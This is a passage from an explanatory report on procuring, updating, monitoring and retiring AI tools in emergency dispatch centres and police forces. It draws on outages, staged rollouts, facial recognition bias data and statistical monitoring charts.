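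Mutual aid is less reliable when the same failure can hit both centres. If two neighbouring centres' tools each fail on one day in 500, and the failures are independent, both are down on one day in 250,000. If only a tenth of the failures come from a shared supplier and hit both, they are down together on about one day in 5,000, which is 50 times as often. A mutual aid agreement should therefore name the suppliers on each side, including the companies that host the software and provide the AI model, because tools with different brand names may use the same model.

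An agency can also lose a service without any update. In November 2025 a ransomware attack disabled CodeRED, a service that sent emergency alerts to residents' phones for cities and counties across the United States. Its owner, Crisis24, abandoned the platform and moved customers to a new one, using a backup from 31 March. People who had signed up after that date had to register again. Some agencies cancelled their contracts. During the outage, officials relied on other routes, such as social media and the federal alert system.

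No staged rollout or update would have helped there, because the attackers reached the supplier's own system. Agencies needed a second way to send alerts that did not pass through Crisis24, and a recent copy of their contact lists. For the same reason, a centre with a hosted AI tool should download its settings and records every week.

### Releasing updates in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released its main software in stages and let customers stay a version behind. Neither protection covered the files describing new attacks, which went to every customer at once. After the outage, the company began sending these files to a small group first and then to successively larger ones, and it gave customers more control over when they receive them. Agencies should check that a supplier's staged rollout covers everything that can change the tool's behaviour, including word lists, prompts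 and thresholds.

For a supplier with 20 agencies, each taking 250 calls a day through the tool, the schedule could look like this:

| Stage | Who gets the update | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody live; the supplier replays a fixed set of recordings | Until every call goes to the right place |
| 2 | One agency, with reviewers hearing every call | 7 days |
| 3 | Four more, with different CAD systems | 7 days |
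| 4 | Eight more | 7 days |
| 5 | The last seven | None |

In stage 2 the tool handles 1,750 calls during a week at one agency. A fault that affects one call in 200 would cause nearly nine errors in that time, so reviewers would almost certainly notice it. A fault that affects one call in 5,000 has only a 30% chance of appearing, so the week is a weak test for rare faults, however carefully people listen. By the end of stage 3 the update has handled 10,500 calls, and the chance that the rarer fault has appeared is 88%.

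Centres that cover for each other should be in different groups, so that one stays on the old version while the other tries the new one. The contract should require the supplier to support both versions during this period, which will last three weeks or more. If all 20 agencies use one central model, staging works only if the supplier can run the old and new models side by side.

Security repairs need a faster rollout because attackers may already be using the weakness. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack during a week's wait, and an attack would disable the tool for ten days. Waiting a week then adds 0.02 × 240 = 4.8 hours of expected outage. If an immediate update has a 0.5% chance of crashing the system for 12 hours, it adds 0.005 × 12 = 0.06 hours, so the agency should not wait a week. But an hour's trial at one agency adds only about 0.03 hours of expected outage from an attack,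 and it would reveal most faults that crash a system immediately, as CrowdStrike's did. Even an urgent repair should therefore go to one agency first, unless an attack is under way.

A supplier may find it convenient to include other changes with a security repair, such as a new version of the model, and so send them through the fast route. The contract should limit the fast route to the repair itself, and reviewers should check calls on the day of the repair as they would for any other update.

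### England and Wales: national adoption in 2026

In January 2026 the UK government published a plan to reform policing in England and Wales, where 43 local forces have largely bought their own technology. The government promised £115 million over three years for AI and automation, and a national centre, Police.AI, to test tools and help forces adopt them. It also promised 40 more vans for live facial recognition, which would bring the total to 50. Ministers expected AI to save six million hours of police work a year.

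The government announced the extra facial recognition vans on 26 January, more than two weeks before its own consultation on a legal framework closed. Local police had already used such vans for years. London's police reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people were Black, which is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups. The figures also depend on London's watchlists and settings, so another force could not assume the same results, even with the same van.

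The police's national database, which officers search with a photograph of a suspect, is a clearer case of demand outweighing evidence. In December 2025 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of its face-matching software. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Guardian reported that police chiefs, who had known of a bias since 2024, had raised the threshold for a match and then reversed the decision after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement and would evaluate it in 2026.

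The forces had reason to complain, because fewer matches meant fewer leads. But some of the lost matches were false, and counting leads does not measure how many. The threshold was a safety condition, and the police chiefs relaxed it because it reduced leads, without first showing that the risk had gone.

The hours saved are also uncertain. Four months after the plan, the National Audit Office wrote that government and business had not yet seen the large savings promised from AI productivity. A national estimate based on pilots also has the same bias towards willing sites as the pilots themselves.

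A national centre could still do some of the work better than 43 forces. It can negotiate with suppliers, publish faults found anywhere, and test tools on enough faces or recordings to compare accuracy across groups of people. The plan includes a public register of the AI tools forces use and how they checked their reliability. Each force would still need to measure its own stops, staffing and errors, and would need the right to refuse or postpone a tool. National purchasing also puts more forces on the same software, so the centre should plan for all of them to lose it at the same time.

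### Monitoring after expansion

A tool that passed its gate can get worse later as callers change, a new hospital opens, staff grow used to the prompts, or the supplier updates the model. The agency can monitor for this using the sequential score from the earlier gate, with two changes. The score never falls below 1, so a long good period cannot hide a later decline, and a score of 16 triggers an alarm. Statisticians call this a cusum (cumulative sum) chart.

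If the tool's miss rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the alarm would sound after about 550 emergencies on average, or in under four months at five emergencies a day. If the rate stayed at 1%, a false alarm would occur about once in 5,500 emergencies, or once in three years. If the centre traced only one emergency in five to save money, detecting the doubling would take a year and a half. Pooling data from ten sites would reveal a shared fault sooner, but it can hide a fault at one site, so each site also needs its own chart.

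Some signals are easier and quicker to collect, such as the number of handoffs per hour, the share of callers who ring back within a day, and the share of alerts that staff reject. A sudden change in any of these doesn't prove that the tool is failing, but it can help reviewers choose which calls to listen to. The centre should also keep checking how well staff work without the tool, since the original baseline will soon be years old.

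### Renewed approval

Approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps two years, and earlier if something important changes:

- The supplier replaces the AI model or changes a threshold.
- The agency adds a type of call, a language or a new power to act.
- A new CAD or phone system goes in.
- Another company buys the supplier.
- Cost or number of users grows by more than a quarter.

The last two changes would have applied to VA. Oracle bought Cerner in June 2022, the same month VA opened its fourth and fifth sites, and the number of users the system had to support later more than doubled. A change on the list should send the tool back to the stage that tests what has changed, but need not stop the tool. For a new model, this means a replay and use at one agency. For a new CAD system, it means testing the connection under load.

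The National Audit Office warns of pilots that drift into live use without proper controls. Tools can also drift after approval, through changes that are each too minor for a vote but together produce a tool that nobody approved. Comparing the current limits each year with those in the original approval would expose this.

### Retiring the tool

An agency should retire a tool when it no longer outperforms unaided staff by enough to justify its cost, when the supplier stops supporting it, or when a better tool has passed the same tests. The agency should plan to withdraw the tool one site at a time, starting with the site that has the most staff and moving to the next only when that site answers calls as fast as it did before the withdrawal. It must hire before the withdrawal starts, because recruits may need months of training.

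Several things can outlast the software. Other systems may still rely on its output, as hospitals on VA's old system relied on data from the new one, so technical staff should trace each connection before they cut it. They should also delete dormant code, because such code ruined Knight Capital, and cancel the supplier's access. Records that the tool wrote stay in use for years, and if reviewers found that it often got names or addresses wrong, somebody has to correct those records or mark them as doubtful. The agency also has to keep the logs for as long as a court case or complaint might require them.
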